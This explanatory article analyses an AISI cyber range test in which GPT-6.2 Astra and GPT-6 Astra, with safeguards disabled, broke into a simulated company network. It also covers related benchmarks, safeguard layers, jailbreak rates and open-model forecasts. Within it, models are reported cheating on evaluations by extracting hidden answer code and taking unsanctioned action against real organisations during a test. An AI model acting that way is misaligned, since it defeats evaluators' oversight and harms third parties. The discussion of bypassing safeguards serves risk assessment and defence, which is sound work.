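It is harder to say whether the lack of cloud services made Zero Energy easier or more difficult than a real attack. A cloud provider employs specialists and sees logins from many customers, so it may notice a suspicious one that a single company would miss. But anyone on the internet can reach its login page, and a single wrong setting can expose a company's files. Attacking a cloud service also requires different knowledge from attacking a company's own machines, and Zero Energy did not test that knowledge.

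The range had no real users, so the models could not trick anyone into giving away a password. It also had none of the old systems that companies collect, such as a factory machine that still works but runs software nobody updates, and these are often the easiest targets. In both respects Zero Energy was harder to attack than most real companies.

Real employees, however, can get in an intruder's way by noticing when a computer behaves strangely or complaining when a service stops working. On Zero Energy, a model could break something by accident and carry on.

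### A narrow goal

A model passed the test as soon as it recovered one secret. It did not have to stay hidden, keep its access after the company changed its passwords, or do any damage.

Real attackers usually have a further goal, and Zero Energy did not test what it takes to reach it. A ransomware gang, which locks a company's files and demands money to unlock them, has to find the files the company can't do without. It also has to deal with the backups, or the company can restore its files and refuse to pay. A spy may want to read a rival's research for months, and a single alert could end the operation.

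This probably matters less than the lack of defenders, because getting administrative control is usually the hard part. Administrators have tools for copying files and installing software on hundreds of computers at once, and an intruder with their credentials can use them too.

The goal was also harder in one way than a real attacker's might be. The models had to reach the most closely guarded account in the most closely guarded zone, but many criminals would settle for stealing the payroll records from the corporate zone. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero therefore doesn't mean it would be harmless in a company like this one.

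The missing defences could also matter more in combination. If a security team, the disabled Windows protection and up-to-date software had each independently stopped half of the runs, only one run in eight would have succeeded. A success would then cost about $1,340 on average instead of $168, which a criminal could still easily afford, but each of the seven failed runs would give the company a chance to discover the attack. If the updates had closed the only route that the models could find, every run would have failed.

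### The configuration error

The fault in the range's network equipment let the models reach internal services without first taking over one of the company's outer machines. Finding and exploiting it took some skill, but the models skipped a stage of the attack.

The result therefore does not show that either Astra model can break into such a network from outside. The models started inside the network, which security testers call "assumed compromise". Testers often choose this starting position because an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment, and the company needs to know what an intruder could do next. However, those testers often have an ordinary employee's account to start with. The Astra models had no account and still had to get past the internal protections.

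The chance of completing the whole attack is the chance of getting in from outside multiplied by the chance of succeeding once inside. On this network, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of succeeding once inside is close to 100%, but its chance of getting in is unknown. If it could get past the outer machines in 30% of its runs, it would complete the attack in about 30% of them, and the chance of at least one success in twelve runs would be 99%. If those machines had no flaw that it could find, all twelve runs would fail.

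The outer machines might well be the hardest part. A company exposes only a few machines to the internet and knows that strangers will attack them, so it has good reason to protect them carefully. The model would also have much less to examine there than it had inside.

Many attackers do not need to break in like this, though, because they can trick an employee or buy stolen credentials from other criminals who specialise in getting them. For these attackers, the test covered most of the difficult work. The error matters more for the claim that a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. OpenAI's criterion for a Critical rating refers to an end-to-end attack, and Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the models met that criterion. They met it only if an attack that begins partly inside the network counts as end-to-end.

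The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network. It could still account for part of the gap if the older model did not notice the opening.

AISI's plan to test the two starting positions separately should resolve much of this. If a model fails from outside but succeeds from a foothold, the outer machines stopped it. If it fails from both, the result will be harder to interpret, because AISI may also have fixed flaws the Astra models relied on deeper in the network.

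### Why the models may be capable of more

AISI calls the Zero Energy result a floor because it thinks the Astra models can probably do more than they showed. The models worked under several restrictions that a real attacker would not face. They had no internet access, so they had to remember or work out things that an attacker could look up. The runs also could not share notes, whereas an attacker whose first attempt failed could start the second with a list of everything the first had tried.

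An attacker could also spend more. A criminal group expecting a $1 million ransom could pay for a hundred runs at the median cost for $16,800, less than 2% of the ransom. Better scaffolding could help too, for example by having several copies of the model work on different parts of the network and share what they find.

A human partner might make a bigger difference. According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a person who is already attacking a network. That person could phone an employee and pretend to be from the IT department, tell the model to drop an approach that will never work, and better judge which files are worth stealing. Most serious attackers would probably work with a model this way, at least at first, because they have no reason to make it do everything by itself.

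Many real networks are also worse defended than Zero Energy. Some are not divided into segments, and many small companies have no security team. The organisations whose networks CISA's red teams took over run critical infrastructure and presumably take security more seriously than most. The NCSC responded to the result by telling British organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

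Whether the test overstates or understates the danger depends on the victim. A bank with up-to-date software and analysts on duty all night is probably safer than Zero Energy was. A firm of fifty people with a flat network that nobody monitors is probably in more danger than it was, if the attacker can get in.

### What outside experts think

In the first few days, press coverage mostly quoted people involved in the test or in the government behind it, such as AISI's chief executive and the UK's AI minister. They may well be right, but AISI had an interest in showing that its work matters, and OpenAI in showing that its models are powerful. Independent security researchers did not see the runs, so they have to rely largely on what AISI has published.

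The closest thing to an independent check is Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which predates the Zero Energy result. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but still concluded that it poses a meaningful real-world risk. This fits AISI's result fairly well, because Zero Energy was hardened but lacked several defences that a fully hardened network would have.

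Some security researchers were already sceptical of claims about AI attacks. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, published *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) on 3 September, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. He criticises security companies that say attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Hutchins replies that attacks have been automated for decades. In 1988 a student released a program that spread by itself from computer to computer, and WannaCry infected millions of systems in the same way. He argues that well-known defences, none of which require AI, can prevent even the fastest attacks.

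Hutchins is right about speed. Five hours is slow compared with a program like WannaCry, which is fast because it repeats a method its author has already worked out. But such a program fails on any computer where that method does not work. The Astra models had no ready-made method for Zero Energy and found one during the attack, so the history of automatic attacks is only a partial guide to what these models can do.

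Hutchins's claim about defences is harder to judge from this test. Zero Energy had many standard defences, and the models still got through. But given the missing updates, the disabled Windows protection and the configuration error, he could reasonably answer that ordinary defences have not yet been properly tested.

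## How does the result compare with earlier tests?

AISI began tracking AI models' hacking ability in 2023, at first by asking chatbots about hacking. No model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

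### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with about 20 computers in four sections. Its planted route has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range has no defensive software and nobody watching, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The attacker starts with access to the network. The accidental head start on Zero Energy also put the models inside from the beginning, which makes the two ranges slightly easier to compare.

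In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The seven failed runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, just over half.

On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the range in two of ten runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI took about three weeks. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but the difference between its two successes in ten on the range and Mythos Preview's three in ten is too small to rank the models.

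AISI published higher scores for both models in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten runs, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview succeeded in six. Chance can still strongly affect a score based on ten runs. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes in twenty runs about 18% of the time.

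A real improvement behind those scores could also be small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten. Scores on tests of long attacks can therefore jump suddenly when a model becomes only a little more reliable at each step.

Mythos Preview was still making progress near its limit of 100 million tokens per run, so its scores probably understate what it could do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run that long at roughly $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Neither model had finished the range when Mythos Preview did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the harder range cost about twice as much as one of those Opus runs.

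### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It has only seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April. It got stuck among the office computers before reaching the industrial ones, so AISI could not tell how good it was at attacking industrial equipment.

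The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten runs. By May, a model had solved both ranges that AISI was using to measure long attacks.

The same checkpoint did twice as well on The Last Ones as on Cooling Tower, even though The Last Ones has more than four times as many steps. Under the same simple assumptions as before, it succeeded at about 98% of the steps on The Last Ones and 84% of those on Cooling Tower. Designers decide what counts as a step, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard a range is. AISI could not use a step count to say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, even if it listed every step the Astra models took.

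### Cyber time horizons

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. AISI mainly uses a success rate of 80%. It calculates the horizon from a collection of self-contained tasks because two ranges were too few.

AISI first estimates how long each task takes an expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on the tasks and measures how its success rate falls as they get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that rate drops to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. That model should succeed four times out of five at a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, if the task resembles AISI's. The time horizon does not measure how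 long the model itself takes.

AISI measures the rate of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months.

If a time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach eight hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

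The estimate changed so much in three months partly because it is based on only a few models, and the older estimate was based on even fewer. But the newer estimate isn't due to any single model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after the February estimate, and both were well above the trend. AISI had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. If Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes when Mythos Preview appeared. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, so this comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, but not enough to account for it.

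AISI could not say how far above the trend the two models were, because its longest task was only 12 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, there is no length at which its success rate clearly drops to 80%. AISI could calculate a time horizon only because it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, their success rates were too high. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many tokens as that limit. In July AISI reported that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving, so a doubling time holds only for the token budget at which testers measured it.

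Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern when it combined the results of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, meaning the model was as good in April as the trend would have predicted for November. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

AISI also compared its estimate with results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. In May, METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's 4.7. The similar rates fit AISI's view, reported by The Decoder, that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If that view is right, a company could not easily make its models better programmers without also making them better hackers.

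AISI listed no newer cyber time horizon on its blog between May and late October, so the 4.7-month figure predates every model in the Zero Energy test. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol suggests one reason a newer figure might be hard to produce. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours at a 50% success rate, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

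AISI has the same problem. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It is hard to say what would count as cheating on a range with no planted route, because the testers want to see whether a model can find an unexpected way in. Reading the secret from the computer that runs the simulation would clearly be cheating. The Astra models used network equipment that the testers had misconfigured by mistake, but this is more like what a real intruder would do.

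### Irregular's tests of two of the same models

Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra included 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which use real products. Another suite, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can carry out a complete multi-stage attack and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular reports these success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
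| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The difficulty levels are predictions, and below Elite they were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. People seem to have trouble predicting which tasks will be hard for a model, and AISI similarly misjudged how long its own range would last.

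Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that the company reports the success rate of whichever scaffold worked best. Irregular also found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered, and that each success cost about the same or slightly more with GPT-5.6 Sol. So GPT-5.6 Sol was only a modest advance by this measure. The large improvement came with GPT-6 Astra, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy results.

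Irregular did not see a jump from no success to complete success, but it averaged its results over many targets, while AISI repeated its test on one. A model can go from never solving a particular target to always solving it while its average over many targets rises much less. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the FrontierCyber challenges and left 192 unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, so it must have solved at least 52 (27%) of the 192 that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. It could have solved at most 45% of them, if all 86 of its solutions were among those 192.

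If Zero Energy were like a challenge picked at random from those that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve, GPT-6 Astra would have had between a 27% and 45% chance of solving it. On that basis, AISI's result was neither certain in advance nor very surprising. The comparison is rough because breaking into one product is quite different from working through a company's network.

CyScenarioBench is closer to what AISI tested, and compared with its results there, GPT-6 Astra's consistency on Zero Energy looks unusual. The model averaged 59% across ten long scenarios and solved nine of them at least once, so it succeeded about 66% of the time on those nine. At that rate, it would get eleven successes in a row only about 1% of the time. One explanation is that the average hides large differences between scenarios, and that Zero Energy resembles the ones the model solves reliably. Another is that the model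 had time to recover from bad ideas, since its median run on Zero Energy lasted nearly two days.

Irregular used its own tests and also found that GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, with higher scores on both FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. Similar scores for the two models on either test would have clearly contradicted AISI's result. Irregular is not completely independent, because it worked with OpenAI on the assessment and has done research with AISI.

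### What a solved test can no longer measure

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. Zero Energy was part of its response, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

Ranges are hard to design because models improve during construction. Suppose a range takes five months to build and should then stay unsolved for a year. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they will grow about twelvefold over those 17 months. Designers starting from a 20-hour range like The Last Ones would need a network that takes an expert 240 hours, or six working weeks. Timing just five experts on it would take thirty weeks of paid work.

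A wrong forecast makes this much worse. Designers who expected a doubling time of eight months would aim for a range only 4.4 times as hard. If the true doubling time were 4.7 months, models would catch up after ten months, and the range would last five months instead of twelve. A single model well above the trend, as Mythos Preview was, could reduce that to zero. These calculations treat a task's length as its difficulty, which is only roughly right, but they suggest why a careful team could be wrong by so much.

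When models solve a test this quickly, evaluators never see the gradual progress that would help them forecast. AISI ran nine models on The Last Ones, from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, and could see them getting further along the chain well before one reached the end. On Zero Energy, one model always failed and two always succeeded. The change came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but AISI can't tell how close GPT-5.6 Sol was to succeeding. Ghanem raised the same problem with capture-the-flag tasks, which a model either solves or does not.

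A better model also cannot get a higher success rate on a range that is already solved. AISI can still compare time and cost, as it did with the two Astra models, or lower the token limit until models fail again. But a model that solves Zero Energy in two hours instead of five may or may not be able to break into a better-defended company.

Perhaps the most important loss is that AISI can no longer use failure as evidence of safety. In 2024 it published a template for "inability" arguments, in which a developer argues that a system is safe to release because it lacks the skills to do serious damage. If a model fails a test that is clearly easier than a real attack, it probably cannot carry out the real attack. Developers can only make this argument with tests that models still fail, and they have fewer of them than a year ago. GPT-6 Astra also has a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of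 turning known flaws into working attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Irregular's Elite challenges are an exception, since neither of the models it compared has solved one.

### AISI's next tests

In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, intruder-detection software on individual computers, and a response during the attack. Zero Energy has only the detection software. Adding active defenders would make a test more realistic and might keep it useful for longer. If the defender is itself an AI model, AISI could replace it with a better one as attackers improve, without spending months building a new network. But the score would then depend on both models, and a good result for the attacker might only mean that the defender was poor.

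AISI also said it would track how well AI models find flaws and break into systems in the real world. This avoids having to build a convincing company from scratch, and the targets change as their owners update them. The approach is also riskier. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations. Tighter controls may make tests safer but less realistic, for example if a model cannot look anything up online.

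AISI expects to test the two starting positions on Zero Energy separately and to test models from other companies. So far it has published results on the range only for OpenAI's models, so it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google at this kind of attack. OpenAI needed only about three weeks to match Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which is a good reason to doubt that any lead is large.

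Testing some older models would be just as useful. If the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview can solve Zero Energy, models were already capable of this in May, and AISI had no test hard enough to reveal it. If it fails every time, most of the progress came between May and September, and AISI needs to allow for equally rapid progress in its forecasts.

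## Could someone do this with the public version of the model?

Someone probably couldn't do this just by asking the public model. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* states that the results do not describe how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions. A customer who gave the public GPT-6.2 Astra the same task would probably get a refusal or have the task stopped partway by OpenAI. But a customer who got past the safeguards would have roughly the model that AISI tested.

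### Why AISI disabled the safeguards

AISI wanted to know what the models can do, and a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have completed the task. With the safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might have been refusals, so nobody could have told whether the Astra models were more skilled or just less likely to refuse.

The model's hacking ability also stays the same when its safeguards change. OpenAI can change a filter overnight, and a user may find a way round the new one a week later. A government planning its defences has to consider what happens if the safeguards fail.

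An attacker's chance of success with the public version is the chance of keeping the model working despite its safeguards, multiplied by the chance that the model then succeeds. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of succeeding was close to zero, so getting past its safeguards would have gained an attacker little there. GPT-6.2 Astra's is close to 100%, so an attacker with a foothold in a similar network, and nobody watching, would succeed about as often as they got past the safeguards.

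AISI could repeat the test with the safeguards on for about $2,000, but the result might not be very useful. A score of zero out of twelve would show only that the safeguards stop someone who openly asks for an attack. Real attackers would disguise what they were doing, so a better test would give experts several days to try to get past the safeguards.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to IT之家's *人类出题用了5个月，OpenAI前沿模型仅用5小时攻克英国最难网络安全测试* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report. OpenAI said that for the launch it had strengthened the safeguards against high-risk cyber help, and that it runs extra checks on users who ask for wider access.

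All of this is relevant to the public product, but it does not cast doubt on AISI's result. AISI had switched the safeguards off, so stronger safeguards could not have changed what it measured. The reply would matter more if OpenAI had also made the model itself worse at hacking before release, but OpenAI does not seem to have claimed that. AISI finished testing only four days before the launch on 17 November.

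OpenAI can also change the safeguards without changing the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological risk tests on several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, which all used the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### How the safeguards work

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, it also requires them during development. One reason for the extra requirement is that a thief who copied the model's files could run it without OpenAI's filters or account checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company isolated GPT-6 Astra more strictly during development, encrypted saved versions of it, and monitored everything it did.

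*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6.2 Sol also has a Critical rating, although OpenAI describes it as the model for everyday work. The safeguards therefore have to work for ordinary customers using a cheaper model as well as for specialists using the most expensive one.

The first layer of protection is training the model to refuse certain requests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra would help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but would not write working attacks.

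OpenAI also monitors the model automatically, using separate programs called classifiers to look for signs of misuse. It can do this because the model runs on OpenAI's computers, so every command the model writes passes through them. When the monitoring flags something, a user of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may have to review the action, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. Asking the user is a good way to catch a model that exceeds its instructions, but it does little to stop a user who wants the attack to go ahead.

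OpenAI warned that these checks would also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. This is hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is malicious, and the monitoring catches 99% of malicious tasks but also flags 1% of innocent ones. In a million tasks, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and interrupt about 10,000 innocent tasks, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

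Knowing more about the user makes flags much more accurate. If OpenAI could identify a group of accounts in which one task in a hundred was malicious, half of the flags in that group would be correct, even with the same monitoring. This is a good reason to treat accounts differently, and OpenAI does so by training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

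### How much protection do they give?

Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59%. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would fail about eleven times on average before succeeding, and each failure would give OpenAI a chance to notice the account.

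But jailbreak attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that works once will often work again, and whoever finds it can share it with people who could not have found it themselves. So the model's safeguards can have a low average failure rate even if one method gets past them nearly every time. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks it already knows about, which is useful but does not cover the ones it has not found.

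The 91.5% figure may also not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. To compensate, it changed which high-risk requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly solved the problem. So a company's next model can be both better at hacking and, until someone notices the problem, easier to jailbreak.

The newest independent assessment, which SecureBio published on 2 December, found a similar problem. SecureBio switched off the classifiers on an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra and gave it dangerous biology requests, which the model itself rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with all their safeguards on had refused the requests throughout.

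This is partly reassuring, because one layer still worked when the other failed, and outside testers found the fault before the launch. It is less reassuring that OpenAI apparently had not found it first. The classifiers hid the weakness, so customers would not have noticed it either, and the model could have been released with one working layer while everyone assumed it had two. SecureBio tested only biology, and the cyber safeguards may be better or worse.

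The Decoder reports that AISI's expert testers got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards earlier this year, and that OpenAI updated the safeguards in response. This works as long as testers find each weakness before criminals do, but they have less and less time to look. An interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days.

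Repeating the Zero Energy result would be harder than getting a single forbidden answer, because even the fastest run took more than five hours and the safeguards could interrupt it at any point. If the monitoring had a 1% chance of stopping each of 300 actions, only about 5% of attacks would finish. This calculation has the same weakness as the one about jailbreaks, though, because a disguise that gets one action past the monitoring may also work for the rest.

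The safeguards probably stop most people who would try this, since most would-be criminals are not expert jailbreakers and will give up or use something else. They protect much less well against government hackers or a well-funded gang, who can spend weeks looking for a way past them and need to find only one. These groups need the model's help less, but it would still let them attack many more targets for the same money. OpenAI's safeguards also cannot affect models that OpenAI does not control.

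### Defenders need much of the same help

OpenAI's models would be safer if they refused anything to do with breaking into computers, but OpenAI would then lose many of its legitimate users. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers test a server's defences by trying to break into it, to see what an attacker could do with a flaw. These researchers use the same methods as criminals but have the permission of the server's owner, which a model usually can't tell from the request.

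Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

OpenAI decides which security tasks its models will help with partly by who is asking. Its Daybreak programme offers vetted security professionals two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, while Daybreak Red also covers simulated attacks. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to be better than GPT-6 Astra at most security tasks and to refuse fewer of them. At first only a few approved Red customers could use it, and OpenAI planned to give it to the rest within weeks. Anthropic and Google run similar schemes, and Google's includes access to Gemini 4 Argon with no cyber guardrails.

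Defenders want this access because it helps them find flaws that developers can then repair. According to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. They also wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were previously unknown. A criminal with the same list could use the flaws until the repairs reached everyone's computers.

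Even with vetting, a customer's employee might misuse the model, or an outsider might steal that employee's login, which would be worth more than an ordinary account's. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, but that training offers little protection if the thief sets the scope.

Vetting also favours organisations that can easily prove who they are and what they do, such as large security companies. The only IT employee at a small hospital may find this much harder, even though the hospital's network probably needs testing more. OpenAI said in November that it was extending early testing of Astra for defensive work to more organisations and individual researchers, which may help. Shao describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses, so the company also has a commercial reason to approve customers.

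### Keeping the tests themselves safe

Testing a capable model without safeguards is risky for everyone else, as the summer 2026 cases in which models reached real systems showed.

AISI's case began on 25 July. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack and some they could not, but according to OpenAI (2026) they did not explain how the models could use the open internet. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

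On Zero Energy, by contrast, the models had no internet access, which makes it much harder for them to reach a real system.

Isolation works only if the testers set it up correctly. Irregular meant to keep its summer tests off the internet, but a configuration mistake connected them. AISI's mistake on Zero Energy only let the models further into the simulation, but a similar mistake at the edge of the test network could have let them out.

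OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside testers and review how it works with them, including how to isolate a test, when to stop it, and how to assess requests for internet access or lower safeguards. These precautions are sensible, but they could also give OpenAI more say over how outsiders test its models. If OpenAI had refused to lower the safeguards for Zero Energy, AISI might have learned only that the models refuse to hack.

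## How soon could attackers have the same capability?

Attackers who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards could wait for an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, so its maker cannot control its use. If open-weight models stay as far behind the best closed models as they have been recently, one will probably match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. The best open-weight model that AISI had tested by early December 2026 could not break into Zero Energy.

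### Why nobody can take an open model back

Unlike OpenAI's customers, people who run a downloaded model on their own machines send nothing to its developer, so the developer can't see an attack, close an account or fix a weak safeguard. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but AISI notes that people who have the files can often undo this easily. Withdrawing the model doesn't help, because existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

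Honest users also benefit from this permanence. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model the hospital relies on.

Anyone can download an open model, but a large one is hard to run. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they would fill about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most criminals would have to rent powerful servers or pay a company that already runs the model. That company could watch for misuse, but the criminals could switch to one that doesn't.

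### How far behind are open models?

AISI published its first study of the lag in July 2026. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, looked for closed models with similar results, and counted the months between the release dates. The models attempted 70 self-contained tasks, five times each. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones.

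On the self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

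DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than a closed model released seven months earlier, so its lag there was more than seven months. But an attacker can choose the best open model, so GLM-5.2's results are the better basis for a forecast. AISI has far fewer ranges than tasks, so it gives the range result less weight. Zero Energy is a long attack like the range, though, so the longer lag on the range may be more relevant.

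When the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result, it cited AISI's work for a slightly different lag of four to six months, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The difference may come from rounding, since GLM-5.2's longest lag was just under seven months, or the NCSC may have seen newer results. The difference moves the end of the forecast by only a month.

Open models also tend to be cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. An attacker could afford about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Claude run, which could make up for a low success rate as long as the model sometimes succeeds.

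### Adding the lag to the release dates

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Adding each lag to these dates shows when open models might catch up.

| Assumed lag | Matches GPT-6 Astra | Matches GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 months (NCSC) | January–March 2027 | March–May 2027 |
| 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026) | January–April 2027 | March–June 2027 |
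| 6–10 months (AISI, most of 2025) | March–July 2027 | May–September 2027 |

The dates for GPT-6 Astra matter more, because an open model needs to match only Astra, the weaker model, to break into Zero Energy. The earliest of these dates is 3 January, about a month after AISI published its result.

KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to have comparable hacking ability during 2027. Every period in the table falls within that year, even with the older, longer lag. Open models would reach that level after 2027 only if they took almost 16 months to match GPT-6 Astra, more than twice AISI's longest recent estimate. The NCSC's forecast is therefore fairly cautious, and an organisation that plans for the end of 2027 might be ready most of a year too late.

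All of this assumes the lag stays roughly the same. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jumps Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If those jumps depended on something that developers of open models could not match, such as much more computing power, the lag would grow.

### Have open models kept up since April?

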